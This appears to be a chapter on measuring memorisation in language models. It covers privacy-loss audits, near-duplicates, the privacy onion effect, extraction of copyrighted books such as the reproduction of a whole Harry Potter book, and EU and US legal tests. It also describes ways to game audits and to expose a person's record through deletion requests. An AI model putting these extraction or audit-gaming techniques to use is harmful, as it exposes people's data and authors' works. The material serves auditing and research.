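A regulator or rights holder usually has to work with a finished model. Sometimes they know a few texts that were in its training data, such as old Wikipedia pages, and others that can't have been, such as pages written after training. Comparing the model's loss on the two groups doesn't isolate the effect of training on a text, because newer pages also differ in subject and vocabulary.

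*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using books published before 2020 and after 2023. Someone could tell the two groups apart by their contents, without looking at any model. An audit that attributes this to the model would find a privacy loss even in a program that doesn't use its training data.

Their remedy is to estimate how much the text itself gives away. They train a separate classifier, with no access to the audited model, to estimate the probability π that a given text belongs to the group from the training data. There are two ways to use the result:

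- **Subtract the worst case.** If π lies between 0.2 and 0.8 for every text, the text alone can account for a privacy loss of at most ln 4, or about 1.39. The auditor subtracts this from the measured bound. One very recognisable text is enough to make the deduction large for all of them.
- **Discard guesses individually.** The auditor keeps every correct guess about a text with π = 0.5, but only about one in four if π = 0.8 and one in 99 if π = 0.99. The guesses that remain are evidence about the model.

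Cebere and colleagues applied the second method to a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. They used passages generated by another GPT-2 model as comparison texts. The ranges in the table come from six classifiers for π.

| Passes through the data | μ without correction | Corrected lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.725 | 0.172–0.211 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.498–0.577 |
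| 150 | 1.856 | 0.670–0.758 |

The uncorrected values are two to four times too high to be valid bounds. The corrected values are believable and rise as the model overfits, but they are low for a model that has seen its data 150 times. A μ of 0.7 gives an observer an advantage of about 27%. The true privacy loss may be much larger, because these are lower bounds from a simple attack based on the model's loss.

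If the classifier misses a difference that the attacker can use, the correction won't account for it, and the audit will wrongly attribute its effect to the model. Cebere and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the classifier along with the result, so that sceptics can test the correction by trying to build a better classifier, though their failure wouldn't prove that the correction is good.

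Sometimes the two groups of texts are too different to compare. Earlier researchers had used Enron emails as examples of texts the Pythia models were trained on, and emails from a spam collection as outside texts. Classifiers could tell the two collections apart with an AUC of about 0.98 without using the language model, and after correcting for this difference, the lower bound was zero.

Some real training texts avoid this problem. Cebere and colleagues point to work that uses random identifiers, such as cryptographic hashes, that already occur in the training data. VaultGemma completed one such hash. An auditor can generate any number of new identifiers, which differ from the originals only in that the model has never seen them, and so make a clean comparison without planting anything in the training data. This works only for effectively random strings, and most of the texts people worry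 about are not random.

An audit without retraining still can't assign an ε_i to a real text. Whether each text was in the training set is known and fixed, so the auditor never sees how the model would have turned out otherwise. The audit compares groups of texts and again produces a single number rather than one for each text.

A low number does not show that the model has memorised little, either. A developer who knows which outside texts an auditor will use could add them to the training data, making the two groups look alike. The groups can also look alike by accident. In a set of wildlife photographs that Cebere and colleagues examined, many pictures are consecutive frames of the same animal. If one frame is in the training data and the next is in the comparison group, a model that has memorised the first will also do well on the second, and the audit may find nothing.

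## Near-duplicates: text that is memorised although no single copy matters

Near-duplicates, like those consecutive wildlife photographs, also make ε_i misleading, even when an auditor can calculate it exactly. If the data contain nine other copies of a text, the model learns it with or without the tenth, so the ε_i of each copy is close to zero.

A small regression shows how large this effect can be. Suppose k identical records have a single feature, which no other record has, and that both the feature's value and the target are 1. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 picks the weight w that minimises k(1 − w)² + w², which is w = k/(k + 1). A weight of 1 would reproduce the target perfectly, and a model trained without these records has a weight of 0.

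With one copy, the weight is 0.5, and removing that copy lowers it by 0.5. With ten copies, the weight is 10/11, or about 0.91. Removing one lowers it to 0.9, a change of 1/110, which is 55 times smaller. The table assumes that the developer adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to the weight.

| Copies | Fitted weight | Shift from removing one copy | Best advantage | ε_i at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
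| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 98.8% | 33 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 60% | 8.0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.0091 | 3.6% | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.04% | 0.002 |

Both factors from the section on linear regression shrink here. The leave-one-out error falls from 1 to 0.1, because the nine remaining copies already teach the model the answer, and the leverage falls from 1/2 to 1/11. (ε_i falls by more than a factor of 55 because it isn't proportional to the shift when the shift is large.)

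An auditor who sorted these records from highest to lowest ε_i would start with the one that the model predicts worst and end with the text that has a hundred copies. The calculation is correct because, as Thudi and colleagues argue, similar examples protect one another. A low ε_i shows someone deciding whether to contribute a record that their decision hardly changes the model, but it doesn't show whether the model has memorised the text.

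One could even game the audit by copying every record ten times. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, explain why this gives no real protection. The copies would enter or leave the data together, so an observer would only need to distinguish a model trained on all the copies from one trained on none, which is easier than detecting a single copy.

### The most influential records were the hardest to reproduce

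Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found the same reversal in a language model. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo on 1,000 unique question-and-answer records and 100 groups of five near-duplicates. Each group had one original and four versions, each with one answer token replaced by a random token.

They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of these 1,500 records, and measured self-influence as how much lower a record's loss was when the record was in the training data. To measure reproduction, they gave a fine-tuned model the question and compared its output with the true answer using BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for shared word sequences.

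| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of output to the true answer (BLEU) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second-largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The two groups barely overlap in self-influence (standard deviations 0.286 and 0.133), so a ranked list would put nearly all the unique records first, even though the model reproduced very little of them. Meeus and colleagues print only one answer from outside the training data. It scored 0.062, about the same as the average unique record.

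One of the near-duplicated records explains where the name "Chilean sea bass" came from. The model repeated two sentences of the answer word for word, including the list of names the inventor had rejected. But it wrongly credited the name to a John L. L. Smith in the 1960s instead of Lee Lantz in 1977. A strict extraction test might miss this copying because of the mistake in the middle of the passage.

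0.495 probably overstates how much one version matters in the full dataset. Each model trained on a random half of the records, so on average only two of a record's four near-duplicates were available to replace it, and sometimes none were. ε_i describes the full dataset, where all four remain.

The last row of the table suggests spotting near-duplicates by dividing a record's influence on its own prediction by the largest influence any other record has on that prediction. This ratio is usually far above 1 for a unique record and close to 1 for a near-duplicate. Meeus and colleagues tried it on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each of the six images with the lowest ratios, the most influential other image was a visible near-duplicate. In the most extreme case, the other image's influence was 0.6681 and the image's own was 0.6680.

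However, they only considered images with above-median self-influence, which would exclude the most heavily duplicated ones. A text with thousands of copies would be harder still, because the influence of any one copy would be too small to measure. The ratio is more promising for texts with a few near-duplicates.

Extra copies don't always reduce the influence of each one, either. In the Pythia-410m experiment of Che and colleagues, memorisation without added noise rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.035 for two, 0.178 for four and 0.552 for eight. These scores compare training on all the copies with training on none. Going from four copies to eight added about 0.09 per extra copy, over ten times the effect of a single copy on its own.

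In the ridge example the first copy matters most, but a language model may need several copies before it learns a text. If so, the influence of each copy probably rises as copies are added, and falls only when the model has nearly learned the text. So a per-record audit might catch a text with eight copies and miss the same text with eight hundred.

### Removing all the copies at once

The natural remedy is to treat the whole group as the privacy unit. In the ridge example, removing all ten copies moves the weight by 0.91, and an observer can detect the change more than 99.99% of the time. The group's ε is about 79.

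An auditor can't get this number from the list of single-record losses. Ten times 0.31 is only 3.1. Wang gives the correct formula for per-instance losses, which removes the records one after another:

ε(group) = ε(record 1, full dataset) + ε(record 2, dataset without record 1) + … + ε(record k, dataset without records 1 to k − 1).

Each term measures a removal from a different dataset, and the list contains only the terms for the first removal. In the ridge example, removing the first copy shifts the weight by 1/110, the second by 1/90, the third by 1/72, and the last by 1/2. The last removal accounts for more than half of the total shift.

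The δ in Wang's formula also grows with every step. In this example it passes 1, so the formula guarantees nothing. With Gaussian noise, it is better to calculate the group's total shift and convert that directly into an ε.

A worst-case guarantee permits the simpler rule of multiplying ε by k, as in the section on VaultGemma, because its ε already covers the dataset in which only one copy is left. For memorisation scores between 0 and 1, Che and colleagues show that this rule is too pessimistic. It gives a limit of tanh(kε/2), but under pure differential privacy (δ = 0) the exact limit is

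- 1 − e^(−kε/2) if k is even, and
- 1 − 2e^(−(k−1)ε/2)/(e^ε + 1) if k is odd.

The difference comes from adding the copies one at a time. At ε = 1, the first copy could raise a model's average score from 10% to 27% and the second could raise it to 73%, a total increase of 63 percentage points. Doubling ε treats adding both copies as a single step, which could raise the score from 12% to 88%, or 76 points. No algorithm with ε = 1 can produce that increase, because the intermediate dataset with one copy must also satisfy the guarantee.

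A procedure that counts the copies and publishes the count with suitable whole-number noise added reaches the exact limit for every k. Che and colleagues ran simulations with up to six copies, and the results were consistent with this.

| Copies | Exact limit at ε = 1 | Limit from multiplying ε by k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.9999 |

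The sharper formula is useful for two or three copies. By ten copies, both limits allow almost complete memorisation, so it helps little with the texts that worry people most.

The proof of the exact formula requires an ε that still holds after some of the copies have been removed, so using a single copy's ε_i would be a mistake. In the ridge example, ε = 0.31 and k = 10 would give a limit of 0.79, although the true advantage is above 0.9999.

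The more copies of a secret there are, the more unpredictable it has to be to stay protected. For k copies, kε replaces ε in the min-entropy rule from the section on what a small privacy loss rules out. With ε = 2, one guess and an acceptable risk of 1%, the rule protects a random nine-digit number that appears up to eight times, but no more.

### Deciding what belongs to the group

Exact copies are easy to find, but a text may also appear with a few words changed, interrupted by advertisements, or paraphrased. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such copies contribute to memorisation. They inserted made-up texts of 100 tokens, each with nine altered copies, into books and continued training four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on those books. They then worked out how many exact copies would have made the text equally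 easy to identify by membership inference.

| Alteration | Value of one altered copy, in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Replacing 15 tokens with random ones, which garbles the text, left a copy worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. GPT-4o's paraphrases probably counted for more than Llama's because they kept more of the original phrases. An auditor should therefore group texts by shared word sequences before trying more sophisticated methods. Shilov and colleagues caution that meaning may matter more in larger models trained from scratch.

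It is harder to decide how much a copy can differ and still count as a near-duplicate. SlimPajama is a public collection of 627 billion tokens whose creators had already removed near-identical documents. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences that each still occurred about 1,000 times and searched 5% of the collection for altered copies. From that sample, they estimated that each sequence had about 4,000 more copies within 14 edits and over 20,000 within 50. Some came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which share a template and differ only in the name and a few facts.

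Suppose an auditor sets the group's cutoff at 14 edits. Roughly 20,000 looser copies stay in the training data, and at this distance each is worth at least 0.2 of an exact copy. Together they would be worth about 4,000 exact copies, four times the number in the group. This is a rough estimate, since the experiments used only ten versions of each text. The looser copies could then hide the group's influence, just as copies hide the influence of one record.

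A group can also be too wide. Removing every article about a French commune would change the model in many ways, so the group's privacy loss would be large whether or not it had memorised any particular article.

Developers face the same choice when they deduplicate their data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* compared 1.5-billion-parameter models trained with and without deduplication. For sequences that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data, removing exact duplicates cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. For sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, deduplication didn't help. The paper's explanation is that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies, and that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a duplicate.

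Shilov and colleagues found that even a stricter method, deleting repeated strings of 50 tokens, would leave each SlimPajama sequence with about 2,500 copies that differ from it by at most 20 edits. Deleting shorter repeated strings would catch more of these copies, but it would also break up documents and remove useful text.

Developers also disagree about what counts as being in the training data. When checking for overlap with test questions, OpenAI looked for shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta looked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. A talk on *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* recommends choosing the definition based on the consequences one cares about. For an audit of reproduction, this means grouping all texts that could help the model output the passage, even if no one would call them copies.

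### Removing some records exposes others

One record can make another harder to identify as training data even if the two are not copies. Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 small classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used the likelihood-ratio attack to measure how easily an observer could identify each of the 50,000 images as training data. They then removed the 5,000 most identifiable images and trained new models on the rest.

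At a false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally found 1.5% of all images, but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that were later kept. After the exposed images were removed, the second figure rose to 0.6%, whereas it would have stayed at 0.1% if each image's exposure were a fixed property. Carlini and colleagues call this the privacy onion effect, because removing one layer of exposed images reveals another.

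Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on the attack, so the smaller dataset doesn't explain the result. Measurement error doesn't explain it either, because when Carlini and colleagues split their models into two halves and scored every image with each half, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.9998. An audit's scores can therefore be extremely precise for one dataset but wrong once the dataset changes.

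The protection came from a small number of similar images. For ten images without duplicates that became much more exposed, the attacker's average advantage rose from 42% to 80% when all 5,000 images were removed. Removing 25 well-chosen images for each one produced more than half of that increase. For five images that did have duplicates, removing one or two raised the advantage by an average of 42 percentage points. Even ten images that had seemed safe, with advantages below 2%, reached an average of 14% when 25 others were removed.

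Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, saw the same effect in extraction from language models. They inserted email addresses into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts, deleted every address it produced from the training data, and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data. The same prompts now produced new addresses. New addresses stopped appearing after four rounds of deletion.

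To check whether some new addresses had appeared by chance, Borkar and colleagues retrained five times without deleting anything, and found fewer new addresses than after the deletions. The newly exposed addresses had been fairly likely under the first model, so it was probably already close to producing them. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones, unlike in the image experiment.

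Adding records can expose people too. When the data contained half of the addresses, random sampling extracted 57 of them, compared with 283 when it contained them all. Some of this increase is because there were more addresses to find, but those already in the data were also extracted more often, in one case about 7.5 times as often.

The order of training can also affect which examples are extractable. Borkar and colleagues found 177 cases in which an address seen early in training became extractable only after the model trained on later text with overlapping names. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, only 10 of the addresses became extractable. Copies can replace one another, so each has little influence, but here both the address and the later text seem to have been necessary. Removing either would probably have prevented the extraction, so a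 per-record audit could in principle flag both.

None of this makes a list of ε_i wrong for an existing model, but as in the property sales example, the list goes out of date once the developer changes the data and retrains. It is an especially poor guide for deleting the records at the top and keeping the rest, because the values for the rest were calculated with the deleted records still in the data. In the ridge example, deleting nine of the ten copies would raise the last one's ε_i from 0.31 to 33.

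Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls several records in a dataset, and knows that they hide a particular person's record, could exploit this by asking the developer to delete those records and then attacking the retrained model.

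## Books in open-weight models: measuring reproduction directly

An auditor who only wants to know whether a model reproduces a text can test the model directly, without calculating the privacy loss. This is easiest with open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and calculate the probability the model assigns to each token. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 such models on 200 books.

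The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers used for training. Half were a random sample, and the researchers picked the rest, including bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

### The probability of a continuation

The 50-token test that developers report checks a single continuation, made by always picking the most likely next token. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different texts. Cooper and colleagues therefore calculate the probability q that the model will continue with exactly the right 50 tokens:

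q = q₁ · q₂ · … · q₅₀

Here q₁ is the probability of the first correct token after the prompt, q₂ is the probability of the second once the first is in place, and so on. The model doesn't have to generate anything. The program runs it once on the prompt followed by the true text and reads off all 50 probabilities. (It considers only the 40 most likely tokens at each position, so q is zero if a correct token is not among them.)

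The product is tiny unless nearly all the probabilities are close to 1. If every token has a probability of 90%, q is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if q is at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts. That requires a geometric mean probability of about 87% per token.

*How much more extraction risk do we find* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the sentence in *The Great Gatsby* that begins "They were careless people, Tom and Daisy". An early Llama model with 13 billion parameters continues it exactly in about one attempt in seven. The standard test misses this because it checks only the most likely continuation, which ends with an ellipsis where the book has a full stop.

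To test a whole book, the program does the following:

1. Take the first 100 tokens, using 50 as the prompt and the next 50 as the target.
2. Calculate q for the target.
3. Move ten characters forward and repeat, until the end of the book.
4. Calculate the coverage, which is the share of the book's characters that lie in at least one target with q above a chosen threshold.

*The Great Gatsby* can be divided into about 27,000 overlapping passages. The overlap is useful because outsiders don't know where the training sequences began, and a model may complete a passage from one starting point but not from another. High coverage doesn't mean that someone without the book could reproduce the book, since every prompt is taken from it.

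### Nearly all of one book and almost none of another

The table shows the coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, q ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, q ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, q ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
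| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, showed little memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*, but its extraction rate for random passages from Books3 was only about 0.6%. An auditor who reported only that average would therefore miss the books the model had memorised almost completely.

Models of similar size also differ a lot. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49% for Llama 3.1 70B, but about 4% for DeepSeek V1 67B and 6% for Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of the same size.

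Llama 3.1 70B could even reproduce *Harry Potter* without being fed the book. Cooper and colleagues gave it the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D", searched for the most likely continuation, and kept feeding the model its own output. They stepped in only to add the next chapter heading when the model stopped at the end of a chapter. The model produced the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They chose this book because the model had memorised it so thoroughly, and it would not reproduce most other books this way.

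A failed test is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a book. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

Longer prompts didn't make the model complete text it had never seen. In a novel published in 2025, after the model was trained, only the copyright notice and well-known quotations had a q above 10⁻¹⁵, however long the prompt. That value is a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold, so chance does not plausibly explain the results.

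### Counting passages with small changes

A page fails an exact-match test if a single comma differs. Allowing for such changes takes a lot of computation because each passage has so many variants. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token passage by at most two replaced tokens. One could sample continuations and count the close matches, but a reliable estimate near the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

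Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, reduce the computation needed to about that of generating 20 samples. At each step, their program keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations and extends each with its 40 most likely next tokens. It ends with up to 800 complete continuations, each with its exact probability, and adds up the probabilities of those within five token edits of the true text.

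The total is a lower bound, since the program may have dropped some close matches. For memorised text, it should still include most of the probability. A continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can differ from the model's first choice at no more than nine of the 50 positions, so it stays near the top of the search. For the sentence about Tom and Daisy, the combined probability is at least 72%, five times that of the exact text.

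The table gives the results for OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data.

| Criterion | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| The most likely continuation matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| The probability of a match is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The rates for Wikipedia passages written after the model's training stayed near zero. In *The Great Gatsby*, the method found 4,324 extractable passages for Llama 2 70B, and 1,606 of these had failed the exact test. Many changes were trivial, such as a missing space after a dash, perhaps because the model had seen several editions.

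A copyright owner would hardly care about that space. But one wrong token makes a phone number or account number useless, so the exact test is better for such secrets.

### Memorised or merely predictable

A model can reproduce a passage without having memorised it if the text is easy to predict. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists sequences that models still completed after a filter had removed them from the training data. These sequences include the rest of the alphabet, "Part 2 — Part 3 — Part 4", and the presidents of the United States with their terms of office.

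Prediction is most easily mistaken for memorisation when passages are short. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data with 5,000 from entries dated after that data. When the target was ten tokens long, the model completed 7.5% of the training passages, and the estimated rate for unseen passages was 1.8%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could have been prediction. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one supposedly unseen passage the model completed was in fact in the training data.

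They used the same kind of comparison to set thresholds for four books, pairing each with a later book by the same author that Llama 3.1 70B could not have been trained on. After removing quotations from older works, they set the threshold at the highest q of any passage in the later book, taking this as the most that prediction alone can achieve. The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. Passages above the threshold made up 68.5% of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was in passages that the model would almost certainly generate within 100,000 attempts. Generating a passage with a q of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second.

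Nobody trained models without the text, so the later book provides a rough value for p₀, the chance that such a model would reproduce a given passage. Suppose a passage has a q of 10% and p₀ is at most 10⁻²¹. If other training runs would give similar probabilities, the privacy loss from removing every copy of the passage is at least ln(10²⁰), or about 46. This bound is uncertain because p₀ comes from different text, and from the highest value seen in one book. A famous speech might be easier to predict than anything in the later book.

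Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, applies this standard to the 85–90% figure for fine-tuned models in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* counted matches far shorter than the usual minimum of 50 tokens (about 37 words) and accepted them from anywhere in the book. Its prompts were detailed summaries that may have revealed some of the wording, and it made no comparison with books the models couldn't have seen. Cooper accepts that the runs of hundreds of words are extraction. Cooper isn't neutral, having also led the extraction studies described here, but the objections follow from the study's description of its method.

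### The prior-aware metric

The metric that Tiwari and colleagues published in February 2026 needs no unseen text for comparison. It counts a continuation s of a prompt p as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

- P(s | p) > m, so the model is likely enough to produce it, and
- P(s | p) / P(s) > n, so it is much more likely after this prompt than after others.

They estimate P(s) by averaging the probability of s after 5,000 prompts drawn at random from the training data. They set n to the average ratio for sequences that language models predict easily. The name "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor" had a low ratio of 3.0, while the odd phrase "Gore's Warmista-Fest" after "I'm watching" had a ratio of 2,544.

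Even among apparently memorised 50-token passages known to occur only once in the training data, about 40% failed the second condition. Altered copies elsewhere in the data may partly explain this.

The metric can miss memorised text and flag text the model hasn't memorised. A famous quotation that appears on thousands of web pages could have a fairly high probability after many prompts, so its ratio could be low even though the model has memorised it. In the alphabet, "K-L-M" is almost certain after "H-I-J" and very unlikely after a random web page, so its ratio is high even if the model hasn't memorised the page being tested. The threshold n corrects for this second error only if the easy sequences used to set it include similar cases. Tiwari and colleagues also warn that n doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

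The random prompts must resemble the training data, which is hard to ensure when the developer hasn't disclosed it. Comparing the passage with similar unseen text seems safer where such text exists, because the comparison passages keep their own natural prompts.

### A reproduced passage does not identify its source

If an auditor has ruled out that a model predicted a passage without having seen it, the model must have learned it from its training data, but not necessarily from the document the auditor had in mind. Microsoft's Phi 4 was not trained on whole copyrighted books, yet it completed four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, all of them famous quotations, including passages from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models had all memorised the same two passages of *Beloved*, both of which contain lines that many websites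 quote.

Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) found in *Memorization* that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity, probably because the text of popular books appears more often in the training data. Outside literature, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that many of the documents that a small OLMo 2 model could continue word for word from their openings were software licences and other boilerplate.

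A developer can search the training data for every document that contains a passage, but the search doesn't show which ones caused the model to reproduce it. If hundreds of documents contain it, each probably has an ε_i close to zero, like the near-duplicates in the previous section.

### Compared with a privacy loss

| | Extraction test | Per-instance privacy loss (ε_i) |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | the model's weights and the text | saved checkpoints, the settings for noise and clipping, and the text |
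| Retraining | none | none for a run-specific value, several runs for an estimate of Wang's ε_i |
| Cost | one run of the model per passage | one gradient per text and checkpoint, plus any retraining |
| What a positive result proves | the model can output the passage | nothing certain, because a high value is only an upper bound |

The extraction test takes little compute. The books study used 394 GPU-days for more than 3,000 experiments, or about three GPU-hours each. The test also works on Llama and other models trained without added noise, for which ε_i has no useful finite value.

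Neither the extraction test nor ε_i needs the full training dataset, but the tester must have the text being tested. An outsider can therefore check a novel they own, but only the developer can check all the training data, including private emails that outsiders have never seen.

A valid low ε_i is more informative than a failed extraction test because it rules out a large effect from one record on any output, whatever the prompt, while the test covers only the prompts someone tried. A high ε_i can't replace the test, though, because a text can be easy to identify as training data and still be practically impossible to extract, as the GPT-2 experiments showed.

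### When a model counts as anonymous

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, set out its test for personal data in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). Under this opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the data, that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and the available technology.

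Because the test protects every individual, a low average extraction rate can't satisfy it. The average for Books3 was 0.6% even though two books were almost completely memorised, and a low average for emails could likewise hide a few exposed people. The reference to reasonable means supports limiting the number of attempts. A phone number that comes out once in ten tries is clearly a problem, but one that would take 10²¹ tries is not, unless a better extraction method exists. The opinion doesn't give a number for "insignificant" and leaves regulators to decide case by case.

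An ε_i for each record doesn't answer this question by itself, because other records may contain the same phone number. A single guarantee covering all of a person's data would be much stronger evidence, though a regulator would still need to know how likely the model is to reveal the data without that person's records. The EDPB also mentions membership inference as a realistic way to learn about people from a model. A small ε_i directly limits membership inference, which an extraction test doesn't measure.

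### When a model contains a copy

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, argue that current US copyright law will probably treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. They find this result unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss.

On that view, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter*, but passages that would take longer than the age of the universe to generate would not count. Each book would also have to be tested separately. The books study concludes that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorisation, because a model may have memorised one plaintiff's book and not another's.

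Courts have so far disagreed, though on different facts. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that also appeared in its output. That year, the High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures. According to Lemley and Cooper, US courts have rejected the claim that a model is automatically a derivative work of everything in its training data, but have not decided whether a model contains copies of what it has memorised.

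The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about the Gemini chatbot, Szpunar (2026) advised the court on 3 November that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). But he considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. The admissible part of the case concerns articles that the chatbot retrieves from the web while answering.

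The Delhi High Court also considered retrieval in India's first decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright, in a case brought by the news agency ANI. Srinivas and Vinu (2026), in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval*, call the decision a narrow escape for OpenAI. When a chatbot looks up an article and copies it, the output is not evidence that the article is stored in the model's parameters, so anyone testing for memorisation has to switch off web search first.

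The measures answer different legal and practical questions:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Can someone get this text out of the model with realistic effort? | extraction test, with a limit on attempts |
| Is the text too likely for a model that never saw it? | comparison with similar unseen text |
| Is the text likely only after its own prompt? | prior-aware metric |
| Would training without this one record have made much difference? | ε_i |
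| Could someone tell that the record was in the training data? | ε_i for an upper limit, membership inference for a lower one |

The first question matters most for both the EDPB's test and Lemley and Cooper's. The fourth matters more to someone who asks a developer to delete a record and retrain, because the answer to the first may be the same before and after the deletion.
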